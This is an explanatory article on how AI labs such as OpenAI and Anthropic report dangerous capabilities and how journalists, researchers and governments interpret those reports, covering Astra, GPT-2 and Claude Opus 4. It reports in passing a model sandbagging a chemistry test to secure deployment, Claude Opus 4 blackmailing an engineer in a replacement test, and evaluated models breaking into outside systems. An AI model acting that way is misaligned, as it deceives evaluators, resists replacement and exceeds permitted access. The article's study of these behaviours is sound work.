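# How AI Labs Announce Dangerous Capabilities and How the Public, the Press and Governments Respond

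## What labs publish about dangerous capabilities, and who reads it

AI labs (companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish part of what they find. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or nobody controlled it, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a person make a biological weapon. OpenAI withheld a language model as a precaution in 2019, and by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic routinely made statements about dangerous capabilities when they launched models.

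The company that issues the warning also built and sells the model, chose the tests, and decided what result would count as worrying. Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, but newspapers, investors and governments still act on the announcements.

### From a test to a headline

The record of OpenAI's model Astra, which went on sale in September 2026, is unusually well dated. In early August OpenAI ran internal evaluations on the unfinished model and compared the results with its Preparedness Framework. This is a safety framework, a lab's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. It sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the safeguards must become stronger. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the top cybersecurity threshold, Critical. A model reaches it if it can find zero-days (software flaws unknown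 to the maintainers) of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and turn them into exploits (working methods of attack) with no human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal. Earlier OpenAI models had reached only High.

On the night of August 6 the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical, and announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, extended its monitoring, and promised to have government agencies test the model. The post included the definition, the conclusion and the precautions, but no test scores.

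Axios reported the news first in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which kept the "cannot rule out" wording and quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily. MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026) described the model's abilities as "potentially too dangerous". Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026) kept the uncertainty in its headline with the word "possible". iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) left it out of the headline, although the site's summary still included "cannot rule out".

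An August 10 news article, reposted by California congressman Ted Lieu's office as *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), discussed the Astra finding alongside the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill to make AI companies keep the ability to shut their models down. It quoted Lieu urging Congress to pass the bill that year. Members had introduced the bill in July, and Lieu gave the interview the day before OpenAI announced anything about Astra, but a hurried reader could easily take the bill and his comments for responses to the finding.

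OpenAI published evidence on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 severe flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI now concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. iClarified's headline turned out to be right, but no published evidence supported it on August 8.

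OpenAI wrote in its post that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". OpenAI's Amelia Glaese gave reporters nearly the same sentence that day, but the quotation in Fried (2026), *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, lacks that condition. Fried also wrote that this was the first time any model had posed such a risk, whereas OpenAI claimed only that Astra was the first model OpenAI itself had designated at that level.

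On September 3, OpenAI released the model and its full technical report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 27 days after the first headlines. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the report's account of its own limits, including the caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Reporters who covered the launch from the original text had a less detailed version of that caution.

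### The channels

A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Some labs call it a "model card", an older term. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) says researchers proposed short model cards in 2018, and complains that nobody has standardised the contents. The reports have grown longer. *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (Workroom Productions, 2026) contrasts six pages of assessment for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in June 2024 with more than 200 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

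Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, is a good example of the long kind. It covers weapons, hacking, the automation of AI research, resistance to jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block), honesty, the model's apparent welfare and ordinary performance scores. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judged, with "some uncertainty", that the model was below CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

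Other companies publish less, and some publish late or not at all. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. In mid-2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* listed more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude 4 Opus and none for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes a more serious complaint than brevity, that labs usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of Anthropic's biology judgement on Mythos 5.1, asked for new CB-2 tests developed with third parties, larger trials with human participants and independent risk assessments.

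Labs also publish reports under their safety frameworks that use test results to support a judgment about overall risk. Samadi's *Reading Tables in AI Safety Reports* examines one that Anthropic issued in February 2026. The Anthropic report's summary of weapons tests includes trials of uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with a model than with other tools such as web search.

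The labs set the thresholds in all these documents themselves, and Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that companies have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They cite as an example Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who proposed capping the risk from nuclear power at about 100 deaths per million people per year, and who thought a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Starr's cap is an amount of harm that people might accept, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold is a level of capability, and OpenAI itself then decides whether its safeguards reduce the danger enough for release. A lab can also rewrite its framework. Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's control. However, Khlaaf and Myers West also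 note that governments have not agreed on any tolerance for AI risk. A threshold written in advance at least gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to.

Labs report less testing through the remaining channels. In a threat report, a lab describes how people have misused its models, who those people seem to be, what they attacked and which accounts it closed. A research post usually covers one experiment or discovery in detail. Executives' essays offer forecasts and policy proposals, mostly without new data.

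Labs also brief governments in private, and the public learns only fragments about these briefings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which the developer "aims" to inform authorities if a model poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, but the developer decides what to tell them. The paper finds no commitment to give evaluation reports to the public. When White House offices asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cited a single unnamed source for the request.

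### What the sentences claim

Most of what labs announce about danger takes one of four forms, and each needs different evidence. The examples in the table are invented.

| Form | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "The model can" | "Model A can write an exploit for a flaw that nobody has reported." | A success that others can check, plus the tools, the human help, the number of attempts and a check that the answer was not in the training data |
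| "We cannot rule out that it can" | "We cannot rule out that Model A could guide a chemistry student to a nerve agent." | The threshold, the results that came near it, and the result that would have ruled it out |
| "It did so in our test" | "In our test, Model A deleted the record of its own mistake." | The instructions, the number of runs, which safeguards were on, and any sign that the model recognised the test |
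| "It has been used to" | "A gang has used Model A to break into two hospitals." | Logs, confirmation from the victims, and an account of which steps the people took and which the model took |

When a lab says "we cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, it is describing what its testers know. A lab that treats a model as past a threshold on that basis is doing so as a precaution, and the reason may be a strong model or a weak test. Anthropic's September card includes an example of a weak test. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models had become too capable for the test and its targets were simulated people. Another lab could have reported the same score as "we cannot rule out dangerous manipulation".

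Claims that a model *cannot* do something are harder still to verify, since the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have deliberately underperformed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model had to answer chemistry questions and came across a note warning that too high a score would prevent its deployment. The model reasoned that it should answer only some of the questions correctly.

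That result is a propensity finding, which means it measures what a model tends to do in a test rather than what it is able to do. A model can be more capable of something and less inclined to do it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI later built a test that put similar temptations beside very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the forbidden targets in 56% of runs. Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. OpenAI warned that these figures do not describe normal use. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calls propensity "a significantly harder scientific problem" than capability.

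A test result alone does not show that a model makes real-world harm more likely. In the part of the series on capabilities, CSIS defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm, and asks testers to name the actor, the outcome and the obstacles that remain. Two biology studies show why these details matter. In one that CSIS cites, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed multistage work. A lab could accurately announce the first result without mentioning the second.

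An invented example shows how details get lost between a lab's system card and the headlines. A lab lets its model attack a simulated office network that has no security staff and no alarms, and the model takes over the network in 6 of 20 attempts. The lab reports all this in its system card. In its blog post, it writes that the model "can autonomously take over a simulated corporate network", leaving out the success rate and the lack of defenses. An executive then tells reporters that the model can take over a corporate network by itself, without mentioning that the network was simulated, and the resulting headline is "AI can hack any company".

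The 30% success rate is itself uncertain. It comes from only 20 attempts, so the true rate on that network could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, and one network can't represent companies in general. A 30% rate can also understate the risk, because an attacker who can retry freely, with each attempt independent of the last, has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Against real defenders, a failed attempt may raise the alarm and end the attack. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a network has defenders, and the blog post didn't mention that the test had none.

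### The readers

Researchers want methods and, ideally, complete records of the tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that they may not get complete records because detailed transcripts can contain hazardous information. Security staff want to know which software is at risk, when a fix will come, and whether they can use the model for defence. The two zero-days from the Astra test mattered to these staff, and OpenAI was still reporting the flaws privately to the maintainers when it announced them.

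Journalists need something new that fits in a sentence, usually the same day. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a website for reading test results, has a guide for them with a three-minute fact-check and a list of overclaiming traps. Investors read the same announcement for the release date and signs that a company is ahead of its rivals or faces new limits on sales. Customers want to know what will stop working. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might halt legitimate tasks unrelated to security.

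Officials ask whether they must act, how soon other developers will have the same capability, and why they are hearing about it now. The public mostly wants to know whether it is in danger and what to do, and system cards are a poor way to answer either question.

One announcement has to serve all these people, so it is hard to tell whether it is meant to inform, alarm or sell. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) opens by calling Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", and the next sentence is about the Critical threshold. A security officer can take that as information, a worried parent as cause for alarm and a corporate buyer as a sales pitch.

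Outsiders mostly can't see a company's motives, but they can check whether it published evidence with its claim and kept the caveats in its own summaries. They can also check whether it gave anything up, which would make the warning a costly signal, one that would be expensive for a company that did not mean it, and whether outside testers or later events supported the claim. OpenAI did badly on evidence with Astra, since the August warning came without results. It did better on giving something up, because it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks and, at launch, kept the most advanced hacking abilities from most paying customers.

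## GPT-2 in 2019: the first model withheld as a precaution

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it. OpenAI had trained the model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence or two in the same style for a page or more. Its best-known sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Before then, no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons, according to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019).

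OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for withholding the full model. It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It also wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the work. OpenAI wanted to give the field time to discuss the consequences before they did.

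The evidence in the post was about writing ability. GPT-2 had set records on several language tests, and OpenAI estimated that it produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. Nobody had yet measured whether its text deceived readers or would make a disinformation campaign cheaper or more effective.

### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

Headlines were using the phrase "too dangerous to release" within a day of OpenAI's February post, but it isn't in the post or in any of the updates that OpenAI published as it released larger versions that year. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) attributed the judgement to OpenAI in its headline and first sentence, but quoted only the milder wording of the blog post. Someone at OpenAI may have used stronger words in conversation, though nothing in the article suggests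 it.

OpenAI later said it had not meant journalists to think it knew GPT-2 was dangerous. It wasn't sure the model was safe, and it was more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, which reports this, partly blames the lab. OpenAI had emailed selected reporters in advance, under embargo. Half of the email was about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such models, and reporters understandably combined the two. The Next Web thought that most of the articles were "quite deep" but that the headlines lacked that depth.

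OpenAI had also let journalists try the large model before outside researchers could. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that no researcher he knew of had seen it, and concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made the same complaint about access and cited the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse". In an essay on GPT-2, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the "too dangerous to release" headline "overwrought". The Independent still used the phrase when OpenAI published the full model in November, in an article titled *AI deemed 'too dangerous to release' makes it out into the world* (Griffin, 2019).

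### The argument among researchers

Most language researchers who spoke up were critical. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning teaching group fast.ai, reported two complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). One was that the model was nothing special, and the other was that OpenAI was holding it back to generate hype. Howard agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of OpenAI's previous model, with about ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). But he thought researchers were missing the point, because the public cares what a system can do, and every layperson he had spoken to was amazed.

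Other critics doubted the danger. Anima Anandkumar, director of machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, told Axios that "we're still very far away from the risks". Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Lowe replied in *OpenAI’s GPT-2* that governments already paid thousands of people to write slanted comments, but a machine could let groups without that money do the same, and let governments do far more of it.

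EFF's objections were harder to answer. OpenAI had published a bulleted list of risks without a rigorous assessment, and independent researchers could not study the withheld model. EFF also rejected the term "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means telling the vendor about a software flaw, waiting for a fix, and then publishing. GPT-2 had no vendor who could fix the problem, and OpenAI had given no date for a full release. EFF argued that if other powerful groups were going to build similar models anyway, secrecy would leave the public less prepared for them.

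Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, conceded that outsiders could not know whether it wanted publicity. As a nonprofit, it could expect more attention to bring more donations. He trusted the staff he knew, which is weak evidence for anyone who didn't know them. His other point, which is easier to check, was that OpenAI had published hundreds of unselected samples and given the number of attempts for each selected one, which few papers did.

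Howard estimated that copying the model would cost about $100,000. The previous model had used eight graphics processors for a month, so one ten times larger might need 80. A server with eight processors rented for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten would cost a little over $50,000. He allowed the rest for mistakes. A government planning to interfere in an election could easily pay that, but many of the people who might build defences could not. But he expected a copy to take at least a couple of months, giving people time to prepare. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model. The following week he told Axios that OpenAI "did the right thing", even if it had communicated badly.

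The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision with more confidence. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, was most worried about astroturfing, the faking of public support. Bogus comments against net neutrality had already flooded the US Federal Communications Commission, but they could be spotted because they used nearly identical templates. GPT-2 could word each comment differently, and its inconsistency in long texts would matter less in short comments. Zelikman expected a copy to be online within a few months whatever OpenAI did. He still favoured withholding the model because it gave lawmakers some time and let the field practise on a case where mistakes would do little harm.

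That argument is stronger than a claim that secrecy would keep the model from determined attackers. It also makes the precaution hard to judge by its results, because a practice run can be useful even if the danger is small.

### Four releases in nine months

In May, OpenAI named its approach "staged release", meaning it would publish weaker versions first and stronger ones later while watching for misuse. By November it was calling this its "original staged release plan", although the February post had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months.

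| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI examined before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | How easily each size produced coherent text, signs of real use, and how soon others could build the same thing |
| May | 355 million | Outside research on how convincing the text was, and progress by groups copying the model |
| August | 774 million | How people used this version, and studies of persuasion, extremist use, bias and detection |
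| November | 1.5 billion | None; this was the full model |

OpenAI's early posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, but they are the same models.

Other groups replicated GPT-2 about as fast as Howard and Zelikman had expected. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the lab had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and nobody had yet published a full-size version. The AI company Hugging Face and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also chosen to release their own models in stages. Later in August, two graduate students at Brown University reproduced the model. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that neither had a background in language modelling.

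The students showed that withholding the model could delay a capable group by months at most. They did not show that the model was harmless, and being easy to copy arguably makes a dangerous model a bigger problem. The other groups' restraint suggests that OpenAI's example had some influence, but OpenAI could not make anyone who disagreed follow it.

In one partner study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University showed people news articles written by GPT-2, and 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had first picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might, so the figure does not reflect unselected output. In a later one, people rated the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model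 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final gain as a reason to release the full model. By that score, most of the persuasive ability was already public by August. But it does not show how much work the full model would save a propagandist, and ease of use was one of the things OpenAI had said it was watching.

Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. The work showed that GPT-2 could be misused, a possibility that critics such as EFF had wanted OpenAI to examine in February, but not that any extremist group was misusing it.

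OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but said this was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose, for example, that one in a thousand posts on a website is machine-written and that the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human posts. Out of a million posts, it would flag 950 written by machines and 49,950 written by people, so only about 2% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. OpenAI thought a working system might need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

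### Did the quiet months show that the precaution was unnecessary?

OpenAI published the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Gizmodo tried the model and got "an eerily good" fake letter from the Federal Communications Commission about net neutrality, but still found it hard to call the model particularly dangerous. The researcher Delip Rao said people had "casually thrown out" the words "too dangerous" without much thought or experiment.

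The lack of evidence of misuse is somewhat reassuring, since people would have noticed a wave of obvious abuse. But the public had used only the smaller versions, and the largest of those for less than three months. OpenAI acknowledged that it "cannot be aware of all threats", and its own detection results suggest that some misuse could go unnoticed, because detectors could not reliably spot the generated text.

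Even a complete record of misuse would have done little to show whether the precaution was justified. If one expert in February 2019 had put the chance of serious misuse that year at 10% and another had put it at 1%, they would have given a year without serious misuse a 90% and a 99% chance. Such a year would be only 1.1 times as likely if the second expert was right, so it would barely help to decide between them. A precaution against a 10% risk will look unnecessary nine times out of ten, but it may still be sensible if the potential harm is large and the delay does little damage. The delay did have drawbacks here. Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University, told Axios that it slowed research down "without actually having a real long-term safety impact".

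In March 2025, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AI to advance in sudden leaps. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led policy research at OpenAI, disputed this (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that none of the caution had been based on that expectation, and that releasing the model step by step was just what OpenAI now recommended. He feared that the new account would lead people to demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before a lab held anything back.

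Brundage is right that GPT-2 turning out to be harmless does not make the caution a mistake, but it does not show that the caution was justified either. A lab can avoid treating every outcome as support for its decision if it says beforehand what would change its plan. OpenAI partly did this in August 2019, when it wrote that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could stop the final release, but it set no numerical thresholds. The company later dropped its concern about machine-made propaganda from its rules. A month after the dispute with Brundage, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

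### GPT-2 as a precedent in 2026

The episode started a debate about when researchers should publish, as the title of CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* says. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, testified to the US Congress about synthetic text in June 2019. But labs later mostly dropped staged release. They added safeguards to their strongest models and then sold access to them.

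When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, people went back to GPT-2, and some repeated a stronger claim than OpenAI had made. OpenAI had written that it was unsure, and an uneventful year does not refute that. On April 8, surprisetalk (2026) posted an old Slate article on a mirror of the programmers' forum Hacker News under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*, and a commenter suggested a compilation of such "classic OpenAI moments". The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* also says OpenAI declared the model "too dangerous to release". Anyone who believes this will see GPT-2 as a false alarm and a reason to distrust the next warning.

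The cases have people in common, since Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei all signed the GPT-2 post and later helped found Anthropic. In both cases, the public also had to rely on the lab's account of a model it could not try, and rivals could be expected to catch up.

OpenAI's evidence in 2019 was samples of fluent prose and a list of worries, whereas Anthropic in 2026 pointed to specific software flaws that the software's maintainers could check. Delay also had a clearer purpose in 2026. EFF had objected that nobody could repair the weakness GPT-2 exploited, which was people's willingness to believe what they read. Programmers can repair software, and even fixing some of the flaws before attackers get a similar model leaves fewer to exploit.

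In a June thread started by AbuAssar (2026), *GPT-2*, the commenter minimaxir argued that OpenAI's caution was fairer in 2019, when nobody knew what good text generators would do to society, and called Anthropic's Mythos warning "a marketing gimmick". The point about 2019 is reasonable, but it is a poor argument about Mythos, because years of using chatbots have taught us little about what happens when many people can find and exploit unknown software flaws.

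## Claude Opus 4 in May 2025: a biological risk warning and a blackmail test

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and reported two troubling findings in its system card. The company could not rule out that the model would help novices develop biological weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. In a test set in a fictional company, the model often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair when emails indicated that the engineer was about to replace it. This blackmail finding got more headlines than the biology finding, although it did not change how Anthropic released the model.

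Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic had scores from tests of the danger it was warning about. For many of these tests, Anthropic also published the score it would have found reassuring or alarming.

### The tests behind the biology warning

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. All earlier Claude models ran under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 is for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in its announcement that the policy also requires ASL-3 when the company has not yet determined that a model is far enough below that threshold.

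For Opus 4, ASL-3 meant adding classifiers, separate AI systems that scan prompts and answers and block dangerous material. It also meant more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company started this work before it knew whether Opus 4 would need the protections, because it expected that some model soon would.

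Anthropic tied its decision most directly to the result of an uplift trial. The company divided contractors into groups of 8 to 10 and gave them up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. In the system card, Anthropic put the uplift from Opus 4 at 2.53 times, though every participant still ran into critical failures.

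Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to be clearly acceptable. This was reasonable because the trial was small and each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. If both averages were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3.

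The upper line, a fivefold improvement, is impossible for a group that scores 25% without the model, because the maximum score is 100%. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible for such a group to meet if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points.

The other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
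| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant from 5× | 2.53× | Below the lower line |
| First long virology task | Rules out below 50%, rules in above 80% | 83% | Above the upper line |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | In between |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Below |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Higher | Above, but so was the previous model |

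In the long virology tasks, the model had to design genetic sequences and plan laboratory work using software tools. Its gains over the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, came from sequence design. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days trying to get dangerous help from Opus 4. They saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

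Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how much hands-on skill matters compared with knowledge, and that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world. But it had run a trial to measure what people could do with the model. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies that July and found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

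### OpenAI's "High" classification of ChatGPT Agent

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out multistep tasks. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model has High biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could do this but would treat the launch as High anyway.

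As a precaution, both labs treated a model as past a threshold without proof that it was. Anthropic applied the safeguards but formally left open whether its model had crossed the threshold, while OpenAI applied the safeguards and also labeled its model as past the threshold.

In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, where even the older GPT-4o beat the average human score. It got the highest score yet on correcting faulty laboratory protocols but remained below the median expert. The biosecurity group SecureBio found that it performed about as well as the earlier model o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience.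 They also found wrong details that could make a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level. This reasoning guards against the risk that a lab comparing each model only with the previous one will approve a series of changes that each look harmless but are harmful together. But OpenAI did not state how much improvement would be enough, so an outsider could not tell why it treated this model, but not o3, as High.

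### What "we cannot rule out" commits a lab to

Anthropic's policy requires the company to apply the stronger safeguards when it cannot rule out a capability, and to keep them until it has shown that the model is far enough below the threshold. This burden of proof makes sense if a mistake could contribute to a pandemic and the safeguards have fairly small drawbacks. Anthropic expected the classifiers to add to its computing costs and to block some legitimate questions.

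The sentence does not oblige Anthropic to settle whether Opus 4 has crossed the threshold. The company promised to keep evaluating the model and wrote that it might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold, but it set no date. It also did not say how likely it thought it was that the model had crossed the threshold. A lab that puts the chance at 5% and a lab that puts it at 60% can both truthfully write "we cannot rule it out".

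This makes the sentence very hard to refute. It would have been true in May 2025 whether later research showed Opus 4 to be useless to novices or extremely dangerous, because Anthropic did not yet know which. A critic would have to show that Anthropic already had good evidence of safety and disregarded it. The planning trial comes closest, since its result was within the company's own acceptable range, but the wide margins make it poor evidence of safety.

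Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53, below Anthropic's published limit of 2.8, but this was not enough for the company to rule the danger out. Nobody outside the company could have worked out from its published limits how far below 2.8 the model had to score.

Readers gradually turn "cannot rule out" into "can". TIME had an exclusive interview with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, on launch day. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo opened by saying that the newest AI models "might be capable of helping would-be terrorists create bioweapons", and attributed this to Kaplan. Kaplan had given him some grounds for it, saying of someone trying to make a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". That goes further than the system card, in which Anthropic said only that it could not rule out the possibility.

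Perrigo also quoted Kaplan's more careful statement that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky. But the article left out the trial's scores and the critical failures. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have learned that AI might help terrorists cause a pandemic, but would have had no way to judge how likely that was.

Short labels leave out the uncertainty about whether a model has a dangerous capability. OpenAI wrote that it would "treat this launch as High capability", which is natural to shorten to "a High-capability model". Similarly, "released under the ASL-3 Standard" becomes "an ASL-3 model", which makes ASL-3 sound like a measurement of the model when it is a set of precautions around it.

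### What a reader needs in order to check

That summer, researchers from several organisations proposed a remedy for the missing details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under these criteria, a lab should name the kind of attacker it is worried about and the scores that would rule the capability in or out, and disclose whether it chose those scores before running the test. It should also print a sample question, with hazardous details removed if necessary, and identify the exact model, the safeguards that were on, and the methods testers used to get the best performance from the model.

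A lab should report its results with a margin of uncertainty, the number of runs and a human comparison, including who the "experts" were and how long they had. It should also state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how much time its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed. If some of this is too dangerous to publish, the lab can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement.

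*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, including the one on Opus 4. Anthropic fully or partly met at most 11 of the 23 applicable criteria on any single test. None of the three companies printed a sample question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated what would have falsified its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but not how it would combine the results, so a reader cannot tell which combination would have left Opus 4 at ASL-2. This matters because the model was above the upper threshold on one virology task, between the thresholds on the other, and below the lower threshold in the planning trial.

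Small choices in a test's design can also hide progress. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio later required the two models to pick every correct answer and no wrong ones, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

STREAM is only a partial check on the Opus 4 warning. Its first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) but not uplift trials, so it does not apply to the planning trial. It also grades only the reporting, so a lab could meet every criterion and still draw a bad conclusion from a bad test, although outsiders would then be able to notice.

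### Eight weeks in a laboratory

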